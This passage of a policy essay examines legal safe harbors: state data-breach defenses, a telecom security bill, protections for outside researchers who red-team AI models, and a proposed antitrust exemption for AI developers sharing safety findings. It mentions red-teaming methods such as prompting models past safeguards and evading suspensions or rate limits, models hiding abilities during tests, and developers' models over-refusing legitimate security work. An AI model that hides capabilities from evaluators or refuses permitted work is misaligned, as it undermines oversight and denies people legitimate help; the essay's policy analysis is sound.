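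A breach also often exposes some lapse, such as a server that nobody updated, which lets the plaintiff argue that the company was not complying with its own program. The Ohio act requires a program "designed to" protect data, so a breach alone should not defeat the defense. But a court would probably need the company's internal records to decide whether the defense applies, as the court did with Baxter's warnings to investors.

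### What other states shield

Later laws vary in what they shield and how much they require in return. The table describes each law as enacted.

| Law | What the company avoids | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | Liability for tort claims over inadequate security | A business of any size with a conforming program |
| Utah (2021) | Liability for claims over inadequate security, and for some claims over its response to the breach | A business of any size with a written program, unless it knew of the threat and failed to act in reasonable time |
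| Connecticut (2021) | Punitive damages only | A business with a conforming program, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully |
| Iowa (2023) | Liability for tort claims over inadequate security | A business with a conforming program that costs at least as much as its "maximum probable loss" |
| Tennessee (2024) | Liability in class actions | Any private entity, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully |
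| Texas (2025) | Exemplary (punitive) damages only | A business with fewer than 250 employees and a conforming program |

Tennessee's law sets no condition that a company must meet in advance. It protects a company that has never written a security program as fully as one that follows a framework closely, so it gives neither a reason to improve.

Iowa's spending condition looks more precise than Ohio's list of factors, but it relies on each company's own estimate of its risk. A company must spend at least the damage a breach could do multiplied by the probability of that damage. If the damage is $10 million and the probability is 2%, the minimum is $200,000. A company could reduce this minimum by underestimating its risk, or spend the full amount on ineffective security measures.

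Utah's exception for known threats helps guard against outdated frameworks. A company that learns of a weakness its framework does not mention cannot ignore the weakness and still rely on the framework.

The Connecticut and Texas shields are much weaker. A Texas court can generally award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a company that really runs a conforming program is unlikely to have been grossly negligent. The shield therefore mostly removes a risk that such a company hardly faced. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* concludes that the law does little to change businesses' risk. The law firm favors broader limits on breach lawsuits, but this conclusion seems right.

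Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a 5% chance each year of a breach that leads to a lawsuit, and would lose $1.5 million in ordinary damages. An Ohio-style defense that works half the time would be worth $37,500 a year. If 1 in 50 of those lawsuits also led to $3 million in exemplary damages, the Texas shield would be worth $3,000 a year. A security program that costs $200,000 would therefore have to pay for itself mainly by preventing breaches. Ohio's defense might persuade a company that was already close to adopting such a program, but the Texas shield would persuade very few.

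Texas does have a case for concentrating on small companies. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas enacts liability shield from punitive damages for certain small businesses* (2025) describes recent class actions against small and midsize businesses, some over breaches that affected relatively few people. To qualify for the shield under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), a business with fewer than 20 employees must meet "simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees must meet a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, and a larger one must comply with a full framework.

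The drafting undermines this because the statute lists conformity with a framework as one requirement and the size-based rules as another, so on a literal reading a five-person firm needs both. Legislators presumably meant the simplified requirements to be enough. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the bill gave no agency new power to make rules, which leaves the question to the courts.

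### Credit for health companies' security practices

A January 2021 federal law offers health companies looser protection. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates a hospital, an insurer or one of their contractors under federal health privacy law, it must consider whether the company had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months. These include practices based on NIST's guidance. If the company had them, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement. HHS cannot increase a fine because a company lacked these practices.

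HHS must consider the practices but need not reduce anything, and patients can still sue, so this is not quite a safe harbor. But the 12-month condition is well chosen. It depends on dates, like the waiting period for executives' trading plans, and it keeps a company from reducing its fine by adopting good practices only after a breach.

Congress may now add a mandate. Greig (2026), in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted*, reported that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill that would require HHS to make private health organizations meet minimum standards, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). If the bill becomes law, rewards for recognized practices will matter mainly for practices that go beyond that minimum.

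### Fixed and moving references

A legislature that relies on an outside standard can name a specific edition or follow whichever edition is current. Naming an edition lets legislators know what they are approving and companies know what to do, but the law will fall out of date unless the legislature amends it. Ohio and Texas both follow the current edition, and Ohio gives businesses one year to conform after a revision is published.

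NIST published version 2.0 of its cybersecurity framework on February 26, 2024, so an Ohio business that used the previous version had until February 26, 2025 to update. Such a deadline withdraws a small amount of protection with a year's notice. A business still on the old version could use the defense if hackers broke in during January 2025 through a weakness that only the new version addressed, but it could lose the defense for a break-in that March even if the new version would have made no difference.

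Ohio's deadlines can also conflict with those of the organizations that write the standards. The payment card industry's council published version 4.0 of its standard in March 2022 and let companies use the old version until March 2024. Ohio's one-year limit ran out a year earlier, in March 2023. Connecticut allows only six months. Texas allows until the implementation date in the revised standard or one year after publication, whichever is later, but only for the general frameworks, which do not include the card standard.

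Another Ohio provision gives extra time to a business that combines frameworks. If the publishers revise two or more of them, the business has until a year after the latest revision to conform to all of them. NIST revised another listed standard, Special Publication 800-171, on May 14, 2024. A business that combined it with the cybersecurity framework could wait until May 14, 2025 to adopt both revisions, 11 weeks longer than one that used the cybersecurity framework alone. The rule spares businesses from overlapping deadlines, but it also gives them a reason to add a framework that is due for revision.

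A moving reference keeps a law current only if the organization that publishes the standard updates it. NIST left version 1.1 of its cybersecurity framework in place from April 2018 to February 2024, so Ohio's reference to the "current version" pointed to the same text for more than five years. Texas's 2025 law uses the framework's old title, which NIST had dropped in version 2.0. A court would probably overlook the outdated title, but it shows how easily details go out of date even in a law meant to stay current.

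When a state's law follows revisions to a standard, outsiders can also change who receives legal protection without a vote in the legislature. This is easier to defend for NIST, a public agency, than for the Center for Internet Security or the card industry's council. A private body could weaken its standard to please the companies that use it, and a state that follows the current version would then protect companies with weaker security. The change could also face a constitutional challenge. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law giving power to a foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight the boll weevil, and held that courts must scrutinize delegations to private bodies more closely than delegations to agencies.

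Safe harbors should survive such challenges more easily than mandates, because nobody has to follow the standard. A legislature could still have an agency approve each revision before it counts, though this would cause some delay. Texas instead accepts "other similar frameworks or standards" besides those it lists. That helps companies adopt a good new framework early, but it also lets them look for the least demanding one. Legislatures that copy this model in AI laws, as Texas did in its AI statute, face the same choices.

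### Little evidence of use or effect

The law firms' assessments of the Ohio act are mostly predictions made around the time it passed. It is unclear whether any court has ruled that a company's program qualified for the defense. Such rulings would probably be rare even if companies often relied on the defense, because most breach lawsuits are settled or dismissed. The defense can still reduce what a company pays to settle, but this effect is seldom visible to the public.

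Without court rulings, a company cannot know how far it may depart from a framework and still "reasonably conform". Ohio's act also does not specify when a business must have conformed, while Texas law specifies the time of the breach. The timing matters because hackers sometimes stay in a network for months, and a deadline for adopting a revision to the framework may pass while they are there.

Breach totals are a poor measure of these laws' effect. Townsend (2026), in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Healthcare Cybersecurity*, reported more than 730 breaches affecting over 270 million Americans in a single year. But one attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare exposed the data of 190 million people, so a count of victims can depend mostly on a single company. Comparing companies that follow a framework with those that don't would also mislead, because careful companies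 are more likely to adopt one.

A better study would follow similar companies in Ohio and neighboring states, starting before 2018, and record whether they adopted security frameworks and whether they had breaches. The effect might still be hard to detect among companies with customers in many states, because Ohio's defense covers only part of their risk.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum. Morse predicts this bunching at the minimum, but nobody seems to have measured whether it happened in Ohio.

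### The 2026 telecommunications bill

The dispute over these bargains has reached Congress. On September 24, 2026, Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign. The hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and in some cases intercepted calls and texts, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

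The bill would create a working group of officials and industry members to write voluntary security practices. Starks (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that the group would have 18 months to write them and would then review them every two years or after major incidents. Companies could choose to have independent assessors certify that they follow the practices.

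Cruz argues that this approach can keep pace with attackers, unlike "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". Warner says that companies that adopt good practices will have more resilient networks. That claim has support, since Biden administration officials concluded that basic measures such as prompt software updates would have made Salt Typhoon much harder to carry out.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects that the bill would limit the liability of major technology firms and states' power to enforce the law against them. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, calls this dangerous at a time when AI systems are finding software weaknesses at an alarming rate.

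State enforcement matters more here because federal regulators have stepped back. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dropped security requirements it had adopted after Salt Typhoon. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC said it had misread a wiretapping law and that the additional rules it had proposed were ineffective. Sen. Mark Warner complained in his office's *Warner Responds to FCC Rollback of Salt Typhoon Cybersecurity Rules* (2025) that the FCC had abandoned "meaningful, enforceable" standards. His own bill relies on voluntary standards, though he calls it only a good start.

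Cruz's point about outdated mandates is a good argument for regular revision, but not for making the practices voluntary. Congress could require companies to follow a standard that is updated every two years. The bill's schedule may also be too slow for the threats Butler describes. It allows 18 months for the first version and two years until the next review, so a scheduled revision might not begin until three and a half years after the bill became law.

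The process for writing the practices is another weakness. Under the U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), the industry members choose one of the group's two chairs, and the group sets the criteria for assessors as well as the practices. Members may not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit their employers. Applied strictly, that rule could keep carriers from voting on much of the group's work. The membership categories include independent experts and state emergency network operators, but none is specifically for customers or state enforcers.

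If Congress does limit liability, it could reduce the risk by leaving states free to act against companies that make false certifications. That would give companies a reason not to certify programs that exist only on paper. EPIC had urged the FCC to penalize deficient or false certifications under an earlier federal plan.

Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill in November. Democrats boycotted the session, which also took up a disputed FCC nomination. Johnson (2026), in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*, called the fate of the session's bills uncertain, since Democrats take over the committee in January. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

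## Protection for outside researchers who test AI models

A researcher who tests a company's AI model without an invitation needs legal protection from that company, and sometimes from prosecutors and copyright owners too. State breach laws, by contrast, protect a company from legal claims by people whose data it lost.

### Who can act against a tester

Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so a tester needs an account to reach them. The developer's usage policy lists what users may not try to get from the model, such as hate speech or help with making weapons, and the terms of service require users to follow that policy. A tester who checks whether the model will produce hate speech breaches those terms, even if she plans to report the result, and the developer can close her account or sue her.

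Two federal laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include software. Companies can sue under either law, and prosecutors can bring charges in some cases. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss a copyright suit by the New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

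| Threat to the tester | Who can carry it out | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the account | The developer | The developer |
| Lawsuit for breaking the terms of service | The developer | The developer, by waiving those terms for research |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The developer or another affected company; federal prosecutors | Each company for its own claims; the Justice Department for charges; Congress for both |
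| Copyright law's ban on bypassing locks | Copyright owners; federal prosecutors in some cases | Each owner for its own claims; the Librarian of Congress for three years at a time; Congress |
| Laws against producing certain content, such as some sexual images | Prosecutors | Legislatures, or prosecutors by announcing a policy |

Closing a researcher's account is the easiest way for a developer to stop her testing, because it requires no court and often no explanation. It can also hurt her more than the threat of a lawsuit, since she may need the same account for the rest of her work.

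### A survey of seven companies

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the early 2024 policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several had safe harbors for hackers who reported security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but these mostly did not cover tests of whether a model would ignore its safeguards or produce abusive or false material. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

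The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described the case of an artist who found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refunds and could lose hundreds of dollars, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

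Researchers told the group that they delayed work, chose milder tests than they thought the risks called for, or shared results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. As the group acknowledges, it leaves out people who never started such research, so it could understate how many the threat deterred. It could also overstate the problem if researchers who had run into trouble were more eager to work on the proposal.

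Most of the research the group knew about used either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. Anyone could download and test Llama without an account, so its popularity fits the claim that researchers feared losing access. The popularity of OpenAI's models fits that claim less well, although the company often enforced its policy loosely, and its models were also the most widely used.

### One promise about lawsuits and another about accounts

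One of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbor, in which a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The developer treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim against them for bypassing its technical protections, and waives any conflicting terms of service for the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

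The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. Under it, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, runs an open appeals process and reinstates researchers it has wrongly suspended. It also promises not to restrict research because the findings might hurt its interests. Without these commitments, a developer could keep its promise not to sue and still end a project by closing the researcher's account.

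In return for protection, researchers test only the systems the developer has listed and report flaws promptly. If the developer's rules require it, they keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt systems, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI models. That June, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to write one into law. A pending bill would have protected research on social media platforms but probably not on AI services, and they wanted it to cover both. They went to Congress because several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government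 required it.

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. There is little evidence about other developers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it was summarizing the 2024 survey. Repeating that survey would be an inexpensive way to find out which of them have changed their policies since.

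In 2025, a larger group that included Longpre, Klyman and Kapoor addressed what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a way to share reports with everyone affected by a flaw. Sharing reports matters more for AI than for most software, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on a rival's model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described such infrastructure as "sorely needed" and also backed a safe harbor for outside evaluators.

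### The Justice Department's charging policy

Security researchers spent years winning the protections that AI testers now want. In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defined such research by three features:

- The researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
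- She does so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- She uses what she learns primarily to promote security or safety.

Under the policy, protection depends partly on how a researcher designed her work, so a careful researcher should not lose it solely because of an accident. But a company can still sue her, and a later attorney general could withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

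Companies have borrowed the definition. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same words in its own safe harbor but also requires that the research be designed to avoid harming IBM. The company may have meant damage to its systems, but read literally, the condition could exclude a researcher whose accurate findings embarrass it.

The definition's larger limitation for AI is the phrase "security flaw". A model that scores a job applicant lower because of her race has a serious flaw, but not a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues therefore widened the definition to cover any unwanted behavior that a developer's usage policy would normally forbid. The department has not adopted their version. In 2024 it was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

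### The copyright exemptions and the 2024 request

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the ban on bypassing copyright locks. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. One of the temporary exemptions covers good-faith security research.

In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI and for sharing the results and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The request grew to include other "trustworthiness" research, and Longpre's group, Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported it. The Copyright Office denied the request in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*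 (2024).

The Office refused mainly because it concluded that the ban did not apply to several common research methods, including prompting a model past its safeguards, opening a new account after a suspension, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. A developer that threatened a tester under section 1201 for using one of these methods alone would now have a weak case.

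A clarification still protects less than an exemption would have. It does not cover other methods, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks section 1201 probably still forbids researchers to bypass encryption to study a model for reasons other than security. Neither the clarification nor the exemption sought in the petition could remove the restrictions in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the terms of service. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) acknowledged that many of the issues raised were beyond the Librarian's powers and might be matters for Congress or other agencies.

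The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out the timetable for the next round, which is under way. On October 28, 2026, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions, the Office said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which now needs a full review because of opposition. The renewals would include the security research exemption, which would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions had until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22.

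It is not clear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. The Office sorted the new requests into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six of them, and none is for AI research. Gayed does report a related ruling that an existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities bypass locks on published works to compile training data for AI models. A scholar may therefore have clearer permission to bypass a lock when building a model than when testing a finished one for bias.

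### Newer promises and the laws that lack one

In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for AI testing that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim. According to CyberScoop, the framework is meant to cover AI safety and other work on unintended behavior, as well as ordinary security. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but its announcement named no company that had adopted the promise.

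A company that adopts HackerOne's framework promises not to sue researchers for testing its AI systems, but the promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts the framework and builds a customer service chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. If a researcher gets the chatbot to give dangerously wrong answers, the bank cannot sue her, but the developer, whose model may contain the flaw, has made no such promise. GitHub partly solves this problem for conventional security research. It shares the substance of a report with an affected third party only after that party has agreed not to take legal action against the researcher, and it reveals her identity only with her written permission. The bank could set the same conditions before passing a report to the developer.

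Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The promise rules out both legal action and technical measures such as suspending accounts, provided the evaluators respect limits on disruption, user data, public safety, threats and disclosure. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The promise covers evaluators to whom developers give access under published criteria, so it may not protect an outside researcher who uses an ordinary account.

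| Protection | Account loss | Lawsuit by the developer | Federal charges | Flaws other than security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | No | No | Yes, for computer misuse | No |
| Copyright exemption for security research | No | Only for bypassing locks | Only for bypassing locks | No |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal (2024) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
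| HackerOne's AI framework (2026) | Only through limited exemptions from the terms | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the private promises protects researchers from criminal charges, and recent state AI bills don't either. The project disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, reviewed ten frontier AI bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten protects good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

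This finding concerns a different group of researchers, who use an AI model to look for weaknesses in some other system, such as a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission. The bills create no offense for them, but they do require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. disclose.io infers that developers will respond by having their models refuse more security requests, including legitimate ones. It admits that developers were already refusing such requests and that the bills apply only to disasters, such as 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the bills may have changed little so far. Still, developers have a reason to refuse when in doubt, because wrongly helping an attacker risks breaking the law and wrongly refusing a researcher risks only annoying a customer.

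Connecticut's law comes closest to a remedy. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", which excludes a test the hospital has approved, whereas Michigan's bill refers only to an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". But as disclose.io points out, Connecticut's definition means only that developers need not plan for approved tests as a danger. They may still refuse to help with them. A safe harbor for this work would have to bar developers from treating an approved test as misuse, and developers would then need a way to check the approval.

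### Which conditions should qualify a tester

Affiliation is the easiest condition to check, since a developer can verify a university email address in seconds, but requiring it would have excluded the artist who tested Midjourney. Longpre and colleagues prefer to base protection on conduct rather than identity, though they give institutions a role in managing access. A university or nonprofit would receive its own keys to a model, authorize its own researchers and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. This is a good shortcut for researchers who have an institution behind them, but requiring affiliation would do harm because developers might come to treat every unaffiliated tester as a misuser, much as some employers reject anyone whom E-Verify does not confirm.

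Registering a project in advance creates a dated record of what the tester meant to do. If she filed her plan on March 2 and the developer suspended her account on March 9, she can show that she did not invent the research as an excuse. But a developer that receives the plan can stall the project or quietly fix what she intends to test, so an independent body could hold the plans instead. Registration also can't help a user who finds a flaw by accident, so it works better as strong evidence of good faith than as a requirement for everyone.

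A safe harbor that lists particular flaws can quickly become outdated. If its scope is tied to the developer's usage policy, then whenever the developer forbids a new kind of output, testing for that output becomes protected research without an amendment. Limits on which systems a researcher may test are still reasonable, but a developer should not be able to exclude its most widely used model. For invited evaluators, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing the scope into a contract that specifies which activities are protected and when the protection ends. Evaluators then have less reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of being sued, and they have a reason to stay within the agreed methods.

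Limits on harm need some changes for AI. A security tester can do harm mainly by crashing a system or exposing data. A model's output may itself be dangerous, so the limits must cover what the tester does with it, including how she stores it and who sees it. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even to prove that a model can produce them. Longpre and colleagues ask governments to provide clear guidelines for this work and, where appropriate, their own safe harbor.

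The usual rule on personal data, that testers must stop and delete it as soon as they find any, also fits AI poorly. In ordinary security research, one exposed customer record proves the flaw, and the tester can stop there. But if a model reveals someone's phone number from its training data, a tester who stops at once can't tell whether it would reveal one number or 10,000. Deleting everything immediately would also leave her with no evidence if the developer disputed her account. A better condition might allow a small, fixed sample and require the tester to delete it after the developer has confirmed the flaw.

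A disclosure delay is as easy to check as the waiting period for executives who sell shares. A tester who reports a flaw on March 2 and has agreed to wait 90 days can publish on May 31. The deadline also prevents the developer from keeping the flaw secret forever by promising a fix. The EU code lets developers hold up publication for no more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the danger. Some exception of this kind seems unavoidable, because retraining a model may take longer than patching a program and the same flaw may affect other companies. But the developer should have to justify the extra time to someone else, because otherwise longer delays will become routine.

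All of these conditions depend on who decides whether the tester met them. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important point and reject any clause that leaves the decision to the company alone. A developer has an interest in finding bad faith when the research is damaging. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree, it tells them to look to common best practices, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

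### When a misuser claims to be a researcher

Developers worry that anyone they catch seeking dangerous material will say it was for research. To address this, Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who can later show that they followed the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise rejects blanket immunity in favor of conditions that someone can verify afterwards. A person who used a model to plan a crime would not meet those conditions and would remain liable.

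This works well for lawsuits, because the developer loses nothing by waiting and the misuser knows that a false claim will probably fail in court. It works less well for accounts, because a dangerous answer does damage long before a reviewer looks at the case. Klyman and colleagues are right that foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway, and that hiding flaws is a poor defense. But they go too far when they write that safety testing adds no safety risk, because a misuser less capable than those adversaries may gain from an account that stays open because its owner has claimed to be a researcher.

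Developers can avoid most of that risk by suspending flagged accounts first and having appeals reviewed quickly. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 accounts a month for seeking forbidden output, and 100 belong to real researchers. If claiming to do research kept an account open until review, any of the other 9,900 users could make that claim and keep using the model. If the developer instead suspends all 10,000 accounts and an independent panel decides appeals within five working days, the misusers lose access and the researchers are delayed by at most 500 working days in total.

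The panel would still make mistakes. If 5% of the other users appeal, the panel will receive 495 false appeals alongside the 100 real ones. If it wrongly accepts 2% of the false appeals and wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones, then each month about ten misusers will get their accounts back and ten researchers will lose theirs. The panel could lower both numbers by giving weight to earlier registration or to a university vouching for the researcher. A researcher with either could keep her account open during the review.

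Someone would have to pay for the panel and choose its members. Longpre and colleagues suggest drawing on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that connects researchers with computing power and partners, and on its nonprofit members. As a fallback, they suggest that developers that refuse outside review publish the criteria for appeals, answer within a set time and give reasons. A developer could still reject a critic unfairly, but other researchers would be able to see that it had.

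## Antitrust protection for AI developers that share safety evaluations

A developer that finds a flaw in its own model may prefer to warn only the companies whose models are likely to share it, whereas an outside researcher would usually want to publish it. Those companies are the developer's rivals, so antitrust law applies to what they tell each other. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed a safe harbor for these exchanges. His proposal also covered agreements between developers to hold a model back, which are more contentious.

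### What developers might share

No court seems to have ruled on safety exchanges among AI developers. The risks in this table are inferences from how courts have treated exchanges in other industries. The small number of frontier developers raises their risk in every row.

| What developers share | What a rival may learn | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A test set (questions or tasks that measure what a model can do) | Which dangers the developer looks for | Low |
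| A testing method | Some of the developer's research techniques | Low |
| A warning about an attack | Which accounts or prompts the attacker used | Low, if it leaves out customer and price data |
| Results for a released model | Little that the rival could not measure itself | Low |
| Results for an unreleased model | How good the next product is and when it may launch | Moderate |
| An agreement to delay a release | When the other developer will not be competing | High |

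Delay is the hardest case because two companies that agree to withhold a product are restricting output, which courts may treat as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* acknowledges this risk and adds that public safety arguments tend to fail even under the more forgiving rule of reason. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

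Developers may still have good reasons to coordinate. A company that waits alone to finish its safety tests can lose customers to one that doesn't. Waiting alone may also fail to stop distillation, in which a foreign developer trains a model on an American model's answers. If three American models have similar abilities, the foreign developer needs access to only one.

### Latta's amendment, clause by clause

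The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has separate rules for exchanging information and for coordinating a delay. Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they act in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, and they do not have to notify anyone. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff.

Companies may also exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting the release, use, training or testing of AI. Before doing so, they must send the Attorney General and the FTC a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The amendment requires no agency approval or waiting period, so a delay could begin the day the companies send the notice.

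The covered risks are:

- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that risks any of these;
- theft or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that significantly threatens national security;
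- weaknesses that let outsiders copy, misuse or tamper with a model, if this could lead to one of the first four risks or would benefit one of those countries.

This list fills a gap in the 2015 sharing act, which probably does not cover a warning that a model hides its abilities during tests. Under the amendment, such a model could count as a threat to human oversight even if no attacker is involved. But the list leaves out most harms to individual users, so developers that found that their chatbots encouraged suicide could not rely on it to compare findings.

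The remaining clauses mostly limit the protection. A company that receives information must use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company invoking it must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it acted in good faith and solely for a security purpose. The clause on information exchange does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The notices are exempt from public-records requests.

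Either agency may seek an injunction if it determines that the companies are not acting in good faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That determination also removes the exemption, which would leave the companies open to private lawsuits.

### Two developers wait and a third does not

Suppose the amendment had become law, and two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each find that their next model can take over the control systems of power stations. They exchange test results on March 3, 2027. On March 8 they notify both agencies and agree to hold their models back for 60 days, until May 7, while they improve their safeguards. A third developer, Cedar, has a similar model but declines to join and releases it on April 1.

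Some business customers then sue Alder and Birch, claiming that the delay cost them $10 million. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, so the two developers could owe $30 million.

| Clause | How it applies | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Covered risk | Attacks on power stations fall under both cyber weapons and critical infrastructure | The developers must show that the test results support the claim |
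| Information exchange | The exchange on March 3 needs no notice | If the conversation turned to a delay, the notice on March 8 may have been too late |
| Coordinated delay | The notice came before the delay began | The text protects exchanges made to coordinate a delay but does not mention the agreement itself |
| Internal controls | Each developer must limit other uses of its rival's results | The executives who approve the delay probably also plan product launches |
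| Burden of proof | Alder and Birch must prove good faith and an exclusive purpose | They may have to hand over internal emails and wait years for a ruling |
| Ban on price and cost exchanges | They may not discuss prices or computing costs when they share results | The ban does not extend to the clause on delays |
| Agency powers | Either agency can ask a court to end the delay | An agency could find bad faith after May 7, because the text sets no deadline |

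The amendment puts no obligation on Cedar, which may gain customers while its rivals wait. If Cedar's safeguards are poor, power stations will still be exposed from April 1, and Alder and Birch will have reason to pressure Cedar.

The clause on delays covers limits on "artificial intelligence" without saying that the AI must be the participants' own, so Alder and Birch might notify the agencies of a plan to deny Cedar computing power until it withdraws its model. The ban on boycotts would not apply, because it covers only the clause on information exchange. Alder and Birch would still have to prove that safety was the plan's only purpose, and the agencies could object. Congress could avoid the problem by protecting only limits that developers place on their own models.

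### How "exclusive purpose" and "good faith" could fail

Now suppose that Birch was ready to launch on March 10, while Alder could not have launched before May because its data center was behind schedule. The delay does not postpone Alder's own launch, but it keeps its main rival out of the market for two months. Alder's safety memo can still be accurate, because the danger is real.

The amendment defines "exclusive" to mean that at most an insubstantial part of the *use of the information or assistance* serves another purpose. Alder can therefore argue that it used Birch's results only for safety and that its commercial gain came from the delay. This would be gaming the definition, because the agreement would still hold back a competitor.

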